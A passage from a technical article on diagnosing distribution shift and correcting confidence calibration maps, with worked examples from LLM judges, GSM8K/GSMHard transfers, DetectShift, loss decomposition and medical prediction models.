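Suppose the map is right on average on the source, so the last term is zero. If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and average confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the calibration error is at least $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. If average confidence also falls to 0.5, the bound is zero, and the map could be perfect or badly wrong. In the reversal where scores of 1/4 and 3/4 swap their true rates, there is no accuracy gap, but the calibration error is 1/2.

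In the main experiment, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second set of answers, it was 0.09. Afrin and Shihab estimated the gap from different target questions than those used to test the map. Using the same questions for both would have given a correlation of 0.44. The Brier score of the raw confidences on the sixteen labelled target questions was a better warning than the accuracy gap with both sets of answers.

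They also turn the bound into a *certificate*, a test that rejects a map only when its calibration error on the target must exceed a tolerance. The certificate replaces the true averages by sample averages and subtracts a margin for chance, $4\epsilon_s + 2\epsilon_t$, where

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4(K+1)/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for $K$ maps, $n$ labelled cases and a confidence of $1-\delta$. For six maps, 95% confidence and sixteen labels from each domain, $\epsilon$ is 0.44 and the margin is 2.67. The accuracy gap can't exceed 1, so the certificate could never have rejected anything, and it didn't in any of 2,688 checks.

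In simulations, the certificate detected 13% of the maps whose error exceeded 0.10 when it had 1,024 labels from each domain, and none when it had 256 or fewer. Its bound never exceeded the true error in these simulations, but its failure to reject a map is not evidence that the map is accurate.

Much of this weakness comes from the comparison with the source. The starting inequality, $\text{error}_t \ge |\pi_t - \mu_t|$, involves only the target, and the labelled target sample is enough to estimate both averages. The margin is then $2\epsilon_t$, which with 1,024 labels is 0.11 instead of 0.33. The resulting bound is never weaker than the certificate's. The smaller margin would make the test more useful for large samples. With sixteen labels it would still be 0.89, so those labels are still better used to fit a new map.

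### How far the judge results reach

The 1,176 transfers provide much less evidence than 1,176 independent tests would, because they reuse the same 40 questions per domain in many combinations. The eight main judges and eight domains give at most 64 independent pairings, and Afrin and Shihab compute their intervals accordingly. Their conclusions about the methods held when they divided the questions differently, reworded the prompt or left out replies that contained no number, as one judge's did for 21% of the answers.

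The outcomes are also less certain for summaries and for questions about misconceptions, because a small language model judged the answers whose overlap with the reference was borderline, including 65% of the summaries. The two models that wrote the answers have only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and all the questions are in English. A larger model would make different mistakes, which might be harder for a judge to spot.

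### Easy and hard maths questions

A map can fail even between tasks that are more alike than programming and summarising. Ma, Schell and colleagues (*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, 2026) transferred maps between GSM8K and GSMHard, two sets of maths problems that differ in difficulty. The confidence score is the average probability the model gave to the tokens (pieces of text) in its final answer. The table shows the ECE before and after isotonic regression.

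| Model and target | Accuracy | Raw score | Map from the same dataset | Map from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.355 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94% | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.304 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 70% | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.264 |

Ma and colleagues call the transfer asymmetric because the map from the easy questions improves calibration on the hard ones, while the map from the hard questions worsens calibration on the easy ones. The last column looks much more symmetric. For Llama, the map is about 40 points off whichever way it is transferred.

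Raw confidence was close to 1 for most answers, which explains both observations. If it were always exactly 1, the map would give every answer the source accuracy, and its error on the target would be the difference between the two accuracies. For Llama, that is $0.82 - 0.35 = 0.47$ in both directions. The raw error would be 0.18 on the easy questions and 0.65 on the hard ones, so the map would reduce the error on the hard questions and increase it on the easy ones, even though it fails in both directions.

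Each of these maps used at least 900 labelled questions, so unlike with the judges, noise in the fit can't be the main cause. The true rate at high scores changed. On the full input, this is covariate shift again. Whether a label-shift correction would have repaired the map depends on whether the distribution of scores stayed the same among right answers and among wrong answers. Changes in ECE can't show that, so one would need the scores of right and wrong answers separately for each dataset.

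The accuracy gap predicts the calibration error well here, although it did so only weakly for the judges. The inequality explains the difference. When nearly all scores are close to 1, the map's average output hardly changes between datasets, so it can't offset the accuracy gap, and the calibration error must be about as large as the gap.

Ma and colleagues also moved maps between the two models, which changes the function that produces the score. A temperature fitted to Qwen on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same questions from 0.166 to 0.824. That is almost exactly Llama's accuracy there, so the recalibrated confidence must have been near zero for almost every answer. Temperature scaling can do this when it acts on the whole vocabulary, because a high temperature spreads the probability over thousands of tokens. The one-score formula can't take a score from above 0.5 to below it. On GSMHard,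 the same temperature lowered Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.295. This improvement is misleading, because near-zero confidence is just as uninformative there. ECE fell because near-zero confidence is closer to Llama's 35% accuracy than the original near-certainty was.

The score can also depend on who reads the answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use language models as readers and measure the confidence they perceive in phrases such as "I believe" or "probably". They fit Platt scaling to the average perceived confidence, then rewrite the answer with phrases that match the corrected value. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% within a domain, but that doesn't show that the map transfers. The map can also fail when the readers change. If a new group takes "probably" to mean 60% where the old one took it to mean 80%, $S$ changes even though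 the questions, the answers and their correctness stay the same.

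## How to tell which shift has occurred

Choosing a correction requires evidence about what stayed fixed between source and target. Unlabelled target data can rule out some types of shift but can't confirm any, because two targets with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Target labels narrow the possibilities further, but one can also use them to refit the map, so diagnosis is worth only limited effort.

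### What unlabelled data can show

The easiest check is to compare the distribution of scores on the source and target data. A difference shows that something has changed, but not what, since covariate, label and subpopulation shift can all produce the same difference. Finding no difference doesn't rule out a shift, because if two kinds of input both score 0.7, their proportions can change without affecting the score distribution.

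Comparing the inputs gives more information. This means training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as for importance weights, and testing it on held-out inputs. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier can't separate the two using its features. An AUROC near 1 means source and target barely overlap, as with Afrin and Shihab's tasks, so weighting can't help. For values in between, the classifier's probabilities show where the overlap ends. If it assigns a fifth of the target inputs almost no probability of coming from the source, source labels provide hardly any evidence about that fifth.

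If the distribution of inputs hasn't changed, there has been no covariate shift. There has also been no label shift, provided that the inputs carry some information about the outcome, because a change in the share of positives would then change the mix of inputs. The remaining possibilities are concept shift and no shift at all, and distinguishing them requires labels. More elaborate monitoring without labels has the same limit. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) tracks how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions, and includes an example of concept shift that this method can't detect, because the contributions depend only on the model and the inputs, and neither has changed.

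### Ruling out label shift

Label shift has a consequence that one can check without labels. Right and wrong answers each keep their distribution of scores, so the target's scores must be a mixture of the two:

$$P_{\text{target}}(S=s) = \pi_T\,P_{\text{source}}(S=s \mid Y=1) + (1-\pi_T)\,P_{\text{source}}(S=s \mid Y=0).$$

The estimators of outcome proportions return the $\pi_T$ that best fits this equation. The check is whether any $\pi_T$ between 0 and 1 fits it at every score.

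Suppose that a language model's scores fall into three bins and that it answers half of the source questions correctly:

| Score | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Share of all source answers | True rate on source | Share of target answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

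The low bin gives $0.1\,\pi_T + 0.5\,(1-\pi_T) = 0.4$, so $\pi_T = 0.25$. This value also fits the other two bins, so the target scores are exactly what label shift would produce if accuracy had fallen to 25%.

They are also what we would see if the reliability function hadn't changed and low scores had simply become more common. Accuracy would then be

$$0.4 \times 0.17 + 0.3 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.75 \approx 0.44.$$

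Under label shift, the true rates in the three bins are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.50. If reliability is unchanged, they are still 0.17, 0.50 and 0.75. Choosing the wrong explanation makes the confidences wrong by 19 percentage points on average, and it is impossible to tell from unlabelled scores which one is right. Garg and colleagues note more generally that several assumptions can fit the same observations but require different actions.

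A share of 0.5 in the middle bin would have refuted label shift, because right and wrong answers each fall into that bin 30% of the time, and so does any mixture of them. With 200 target answers, the standard error of that share is about 3 percentage points, so chance wouldn't explain a gap of 20 points. A share above 0.5 in the low bin would also refute label shift, because it would require a negative $\pi_T$. In practice, the source shares are estimates too, so the test has to allow for error in both the source and target shares.

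Ruling out label shift doesn't establish covariate shift or any other type. A prior correction may still work, because label shift can hold within groups even when it fails overall. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines *conditional probability shift*, in which the probability of the outcome given some features, such as age, changes, but the distribution of the remaining features given those features and the outcome stays the same. For example, a disease might become more common only among older people, while its symptoms at each age stay the same. For each age group, one would then check the mixture equation and correct the map.

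### How many labels separate the two explanations

In the three-bin example, accuracy would be 25% under label shift and 44% if reliability were unchanged. With 100 randomly chosen target answers labelled, one can conclude label shift if at most 34 are right and unchanged reliability otherwise. This rule has less than a 3% chance of error whichever explanation is true. With only 16 labelled answers and a cut-off of five, it would be wrong about a fifth of the time.

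Choosing which answers to label can reduce the number needed. The predicted rates differ by 25 points in the middle and high bins but by only 10 in the low one, so 30 labels from each of the upper two bins do about as well as 100 random ones. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends detecting label shift by labelling cases spread across the range of inputs, rather than those the model is least sure about. Estimating accuracy on the target from a non-random sample requires weighting the cases to match the target's proportions.

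This calculation assumes that one of the two explanations is true. An accuracy of 35% would fit neither, and 25% would also occur if the true rate were 25% in every bin. Testing for label shift takes fewer labels than testing for concept shift, according to the same work on digital health, because overall proportions are easier to estimate than the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### Testing each part of the distribution

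With labelled cases from both source and target, one can test more than the overall accuracy. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, propose a method called DetectShift that tests for changes in $P(X,Y)$, $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$. It measures each change by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log ratio of target to source probability over target cases. For the inputs,

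$$\text{KL}_X = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\left[\ln \frac{P_{\text{target}}(X)}{P_{\text{source}}(X)}\right],$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Since $P(X,Y)$ equals both $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, one can split the total change in two ways:

$$\text{KL}_{X,Y} = \text{KL}_X + \text{KL}_{Y \mid X} = \text{KL}_Y + \text{KL}_{X \mid Y}.$$

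Under covariate shift $\text{KL}_{Y \mid X}$ is zero, and under label shift $\text{KL}_{X \mid Y}$ is zero. The table shows both splits for the three-bin example, with the score in place of the input.

| Change in | If label shift | If reliability is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and outcomes together | 0.131 | 0.029 |
| Scores | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Outcomes given the score | 0.102 | 0 |
| Outcomes | 0.131 | 0.007 |
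| Scores given the outcome | 0 | 0.022 |

The scores change by the same amount in both columns, which is why unlabelled data couldn't separate them. DetectShift estimates such numbers from samples and tests whether they could be due to chance:

1. Pool the labelled source and target cases, mark each with its origin, and split the pool into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, fit classifiers that predict a case's origin from $X$ and $Y$ together, from $X$ alone and from $Y$ alone. The odds that a case is from the target, adjusted for the two sample sizes, estimate the ratio of target to source probability. If $Y$ has only a few values, simple counts can replace the last classifier.
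3. Average the logarithms of these ratios over the target cases in the test part. This gives $\text{KL}_{X,Y}$, $\text{KL}_X$ and $\text{KL}_Y$, and subtraction gives the other two.
4. Recalculate each number on many altered copies of the test data from which the change in question has been removed. If few copies give a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

How DetectShift alters the data depends on the test. For $P(X,Y)$, $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$, it shuffles the marks of origin (source or target) among all cases. For $P(X \mid Y)$, it shuffles them only among cases with the same outcome, so a change in outcome proportions doesn't cause a false alarm. For $P(Y \mid X)$, shuffling among cases with the same input is usually impossible because few inputs occur twice. DetectShift instead fits a model of $P(Y \mid X)$ on the training part of the data and replaces each target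 outcome with a random draw from that model.

This makes the $P(Y \mid X)$ test the least reliable of the five. The shuffling tests keep the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, such as 5%. For $P(Y \mid X)$, the proven limit is that level plus the distance between the model's distribution of outcomes and the true one, measured over all target test cases together. Even a small error in the model can make this distance large. Suppose the true rate is 0.70 for every input and the model predicts 0.65. With a 5% level, the limit is then about 24% for 20 target test cases and 82% for 500. The actual false-alarm rate may be lower, but a rejection could reflect a poor model instead of a shift.

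For a calibration map, one can sort the scores into bins and shuffle the source and target markers within each bin. This tests whether the true rate within any bin has changed, which is what matters for the map, and it needs no model of $P(Y \mid X)$. The procedure is the $P(X \mid Y)$ test with the roles of score and outcome exchanged.

### What DetectShift found

In simulations with 2,500 training and 2,500 test cases, the tests rejected about 5% of the time when nothing had changed and almost always when the shift was large. Each test's rejection rate rose only when the kind of change it tests for had occurred. With 500 cases, DetectShift found changes in $P(X)$ and $P(Y)$ about as often as existing tests, and changes in the two conditional distributions much more often. These results probably overstate how well the $P(Y \mid X)$ test works in practice, because Maia Polo and colleagues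 gave it the exact source distribution in the comparison with existing tests and fitted a model of the correct form in the earlier simulations.

The next experiment used MNIST digits as the source and mixed in up to 50% USPS digits to make the targets. DetectShift found changes in $P(X)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$ but none in $P(Y)$ or $P(Y \mid X)$, a pattern that fits covariate shift. Importance weighting did improve a digit classifier's predictions on these targets. Other experiments created label shift by resampling photographs and product reviews. Unless the shift was very small, DetectShift correctly found changes in $P(X)$, $P(Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ but none in $P(X \mid Y)$. The competing tests missed the change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

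The sizes of the changes can help identify the shift, as in Maia Polo and colleagues' credit data on a million Brazilians. The outcome is whether someone will be at least 30 days late with a payment in the next three months. The distribution of inputs moved steadily away from where it was in August 2019. From February 2020, when the outcomes began to cover the pandemic, changes in $P(Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ made up more of the total change. The researchers suggest that relief measures by banks may be the reason, but nobody knows which shifts occurred, so this example doesn't test the method's accuracy.

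These experiments used thousands of labelled cases. With 50 labels, a test may fail to reject because it has too little data, so a failure to reject wouldn't show that $P(X \mid Y)$ is the same on source and target.

### Splitting a drop in performance

A clearly detectable shift can be harmless, so it also helps to know how much damage each change did. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the increase in a model's average loss between changes in $P(X)$ and changes in $P(Y \mid X)$. Let $R_D(x)$ be the average loss at input $x$ on distribution $D$. One can compare $R_{\text{source}}(x)$ with $R_{\text{target}}(x)$ only at inputs that occur on both, so they define a shared distribution

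$$P_{\text{shared}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{source}}(x)\,P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)+P_{\text{target}}(x)},$$

which is large only where both probabilities are. The increase in loss is then the sum of

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[R_{\text{source}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[R_{\text{source}}] && \text{(harder inputs become more common)}\\
&\mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{source}}] && \text{(}P(Y \mid X)\text{ changes)}\\
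&\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[R_{\text{target}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}[R_{\text{target}}] && \text{(inputs rare or absent on the source)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose again that inputs A and B both score 0.7, have true rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and are equally common on the source. On the target, three quarters of the inputs are B, and B's true rate has fallen to 0.3. The Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.31. The shared distribution is 36% A and 64% B, and the three terms are 0.023, 0.051 and 0.026. The second term, about half of the increase, comes from the change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

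To estimate the terms, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to separate source from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, they weight each source case by the probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source. These weights are at most 1, so they avoid the huge ratios that can make importance weighting unreliable. If the two sets don't overlap, though, there are no shared inputs on which to compare them.

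They tested the method on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job:

| Training data and target | Accuracy on target | Main cause of the drop | Remedy | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia without education levels, used in Maryland | 61% | $P(Y \mid X)$ | add education levels | 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | 66% | inputs rare or absent on the source | collect data on all ages | 73% |
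| Too many people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | 69% | inputs, with more overlap | reweight the training data | 80% |

Cai and colleagues knew what they had changed in each case, so these examples show that the method can find a known cause but don't measure how often it finds an unknown one.

They also used it to examine a satellite image classifier trained with DANN, a method that makes source and target features hard to tell apart. The training reduced the loss due to changed features but increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and outcomes. The classifier did no better on the target than one with standard training.

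The Brier score can be a misleading loss to split for a calibration map. If the true rate at score $s$ changes from $r_{\text{source}}$ to $r_{\text{target}}$, the Brier score there changes by $(r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{source}})(1 - 2g(s))$. Suppose answers that the map gives a confidence of 0.2 were right 20% of the time and are now right 10% of the time. The map is therefore wrong at that score, but the Brier score there has improved by 0.06. Using the signed error $Y - g(S)$ as the loss, and $S$ in place of $X$, makes the middle term the average change in the true rate. Increases and decreases can still cancel in that average, so one has to check different ranges of the score separately.

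### Testing the map itself

A more direct test looks at how the map's confidences relate to outcomes on the target. One takes labelled target cases and fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the map's output:

$$P_{\text{target}}(Y=1 \mid S) = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(g(S)) + b\big).$$

This is Platt scaling applied to $g(S)$. If the map is still right, the slope $a$ is 1 and the intercept $b$ is 0. If it was right on the source and label shift has occurred, the slope is still 1 and the intercept is the constant $\delta$ from the prior correction.

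In the three-bin example, the slope is 1 in both cases, but the intercept is $\ln(1/3) \approx -1.10$ under label shift and 0 if reliability is unchanged. With labels for 100 randomly chosen examples and the slope fixed at 1, the standard error of the intercept is about 0.25 under label shift, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. Near a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.25 in the log-odds is about six percentage points.

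A changed slope is evidence against label shift. With the earlier true rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, graders who reverse one verdict in ten at random produce a slope of about 0.7 and an intercept of 0. Label shift could not produce that slope, because it changes only the proportions of right and wrong answers. If the map didn't fit the source perfectly, the baseline for the target's slope should be the slope on held-out source data, not 1.

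The slope is harder to estimate than the intercept. In the three-bin example, its standard error is about 0.27 with 100 labels, and reducing it to 0.1 would take around 700. In the harder test discussed under label shift, where the share of hard questions rose from half to three quarters, the slope on the target is 0.77. A slope this far from 1 could easily go undetected with 100 labels, even though the label-shift estimators made calibration much worse in that test.

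An intercept that has changed while the slope stays at 1 doesn't prove label shift, because factorizable joint shift with a sufficient score has the same effect. Under label shift, the intercept must also equal the change in the log-odds of the base rate. In the three-bin example, accuracy falls from 50% to 25%, a change of $-1.10$ in the log-odds, which matches the intercept. In the earlier example of factorizable joint shift, the base rate fell only from 50% to 41%, a change of $-0.36$ in the log-odds, but the intercept needed was $-1.39$.

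Label shift also leaves the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among right answers and among wrong answers. Tasche points out that a different AUROC on the target therefore rules out label shift. An unchanged AUROC doesn't confirm label shift, however. In the three-bin example, the AUROC is 0.76 on the source. On the target, it is still 0.76 under label shift and 0.77 if reliability is unchanged. No realistic number of labels would be enough to tell those two values apart, but the intercept easily distinguishes the two explanations.

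### What the origin of the data adds

When an assumption can't be tested from the data, knowing how the data were generated can make it more plausible. Label shift is more plausible when outcomes cause inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is more plausible when inputs cause outcomes, as age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, derives what should happen to a medical model in each case. When inputs cause outcomes, as they often do in prognosis, a new mix of patients leaves calibration intact but changes the AUROC. When outcomes cause inputs, as in much of diagnosis, the AUROC stays the same but calibration changes. If both stay the same, the new setting may just not have been different enough to test the model.

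His simulation compares screening, a general practice and a hospital. In the diagnostic version, 20% of patients are ill in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in the hospital. A single input follows a normal distribution with mean 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. The AUROC is 0.76 in every setting, but a patient whose input is 0.5 has a 20% chance of being ill in screening and a 50% chance in the hospital. In the prognostic version, each input carries the same risk in every setting, but the AUROC is about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital.

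The claim about prognosis requires more than ordinary calibration. Van Amsterdam measures calibration error against $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, so a score that is perfectly calibrated in his sense is also sufficient, unlike the score of 0.7 that inputs A and B share. He also compared published heart-disease models with their later validation studies and found that the AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. Only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies covered diagnostic models, so this is weak evidence for a difference.

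The causal direction can't be inferred from a drop in performance alone. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) give an example in which either $X$ is $Y$ plus noise or $Y$ is $X$ plus noise, and the mean of the cause changes. A linear model's squared error rises by the same amount in both cases. Labelled data from source and target would distinguish the two cases, because the line that best predicts $Y$ from $X$ moves only when $Y$ is the cause. But Zhang, Singh and colleagues argue that in general one needs outside knowledge of how the data arise.

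Knowing the causal direction may not settle the type of shift, because a third variable can affect both the input and the outcome. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) discusses heart recordings (ECGs), which depend on the patient's illness and age, while age also affects the risk of illness. An older population has a different share of ill patients and a different distribution of ECGs among the ill, so the shift is neither pure label shift nor covariate shift in the ECG alone. The probability of illness given both ECG and age stays fixed, so the model should use age as an input.

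That advice depends on age having the same relation to illness in both populations. One can check this by comparing the share of each age group that is ill in the two populations, which requires labels and ages but no ECGs. In the ECG data, these shares were roughly the same, as expected, since Blaas and colleagues had created the shift by resampling patients by age. Adding age to the model improved accuracy and AUROC only slightly, and not for every diagnosis. If the relation between the added variable and the illness changes, including the variable can make predictions worse.

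### From evidence to action

1. **Ask what people already know has changed.** If there is a new version of the model, fit a new map. If the grading rule or the answer key has changed, regrade stored answers and refit.
2. **Check the overlap.** If a classifier can separate source inputs from target inputs almost perfectly, don't use importance weights on those inputs. Try a coarser description only if there is a reason to think that it keeps the probability of a correct answer fixed.
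3. **Check the mixture equation.** If no mixture of the source's right and wrong answers fits the target's scores, don't apply a prior correction to the whole target. It may still work within known groups.
4. **Without target labels, require a reason for each correction.** Use the prior correction if the scores fit a mixture and the data arise in a way that makes label shift plausible. Use importance weights if the inputs overlap and the features account for what affects accuracy. If only the mix of known groups has changed, use a map for each group. Otherwise, treat the map's confidences on the target as unverified.
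5. **If labels are affordable, label about 100 random target cases and fit the intercept and slope.** If the estimates are close to 0 and 1, with errors small enough for the intended use, keep the map. If only the intercept has moved, add it to the map's log-odds. This is the right correction for that target whether or not the cause was label shift. If the slope has moved too, refit both.
6. **Compare the candidates on target labels that weren't used to fit them.** Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample than setting some labels aside permanently. Choose by Brier score or log loss.

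When a single target has enough labels to refit the map accurately, identifying the shift is of little use for calibration, because the refitted map doesn't depend on which shift occurred. The results with sixteen labels suggest that refitting a single parameter is safer than trying to identify the shift when only a handful of labels are available.

Further diagnosis is worthwhile if the same kind of shift will recur. If a hospital has established that each flu season is close to label shift, it can correct next winter's map using only the prevalence. A company with 50 customers may be unable to label 100 answers for each, but it could label several hundred across a few customers to find out which correction works for the rest. Labels can also show where to look for a cause. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) searches for the smallest set of features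 whose changed relation to the outcome explains the loss in performance. For example, if most of the change involves questions about current office-holders, a team could update the answer key and fit a separate map for those questions, while keeping the existing map for all others.
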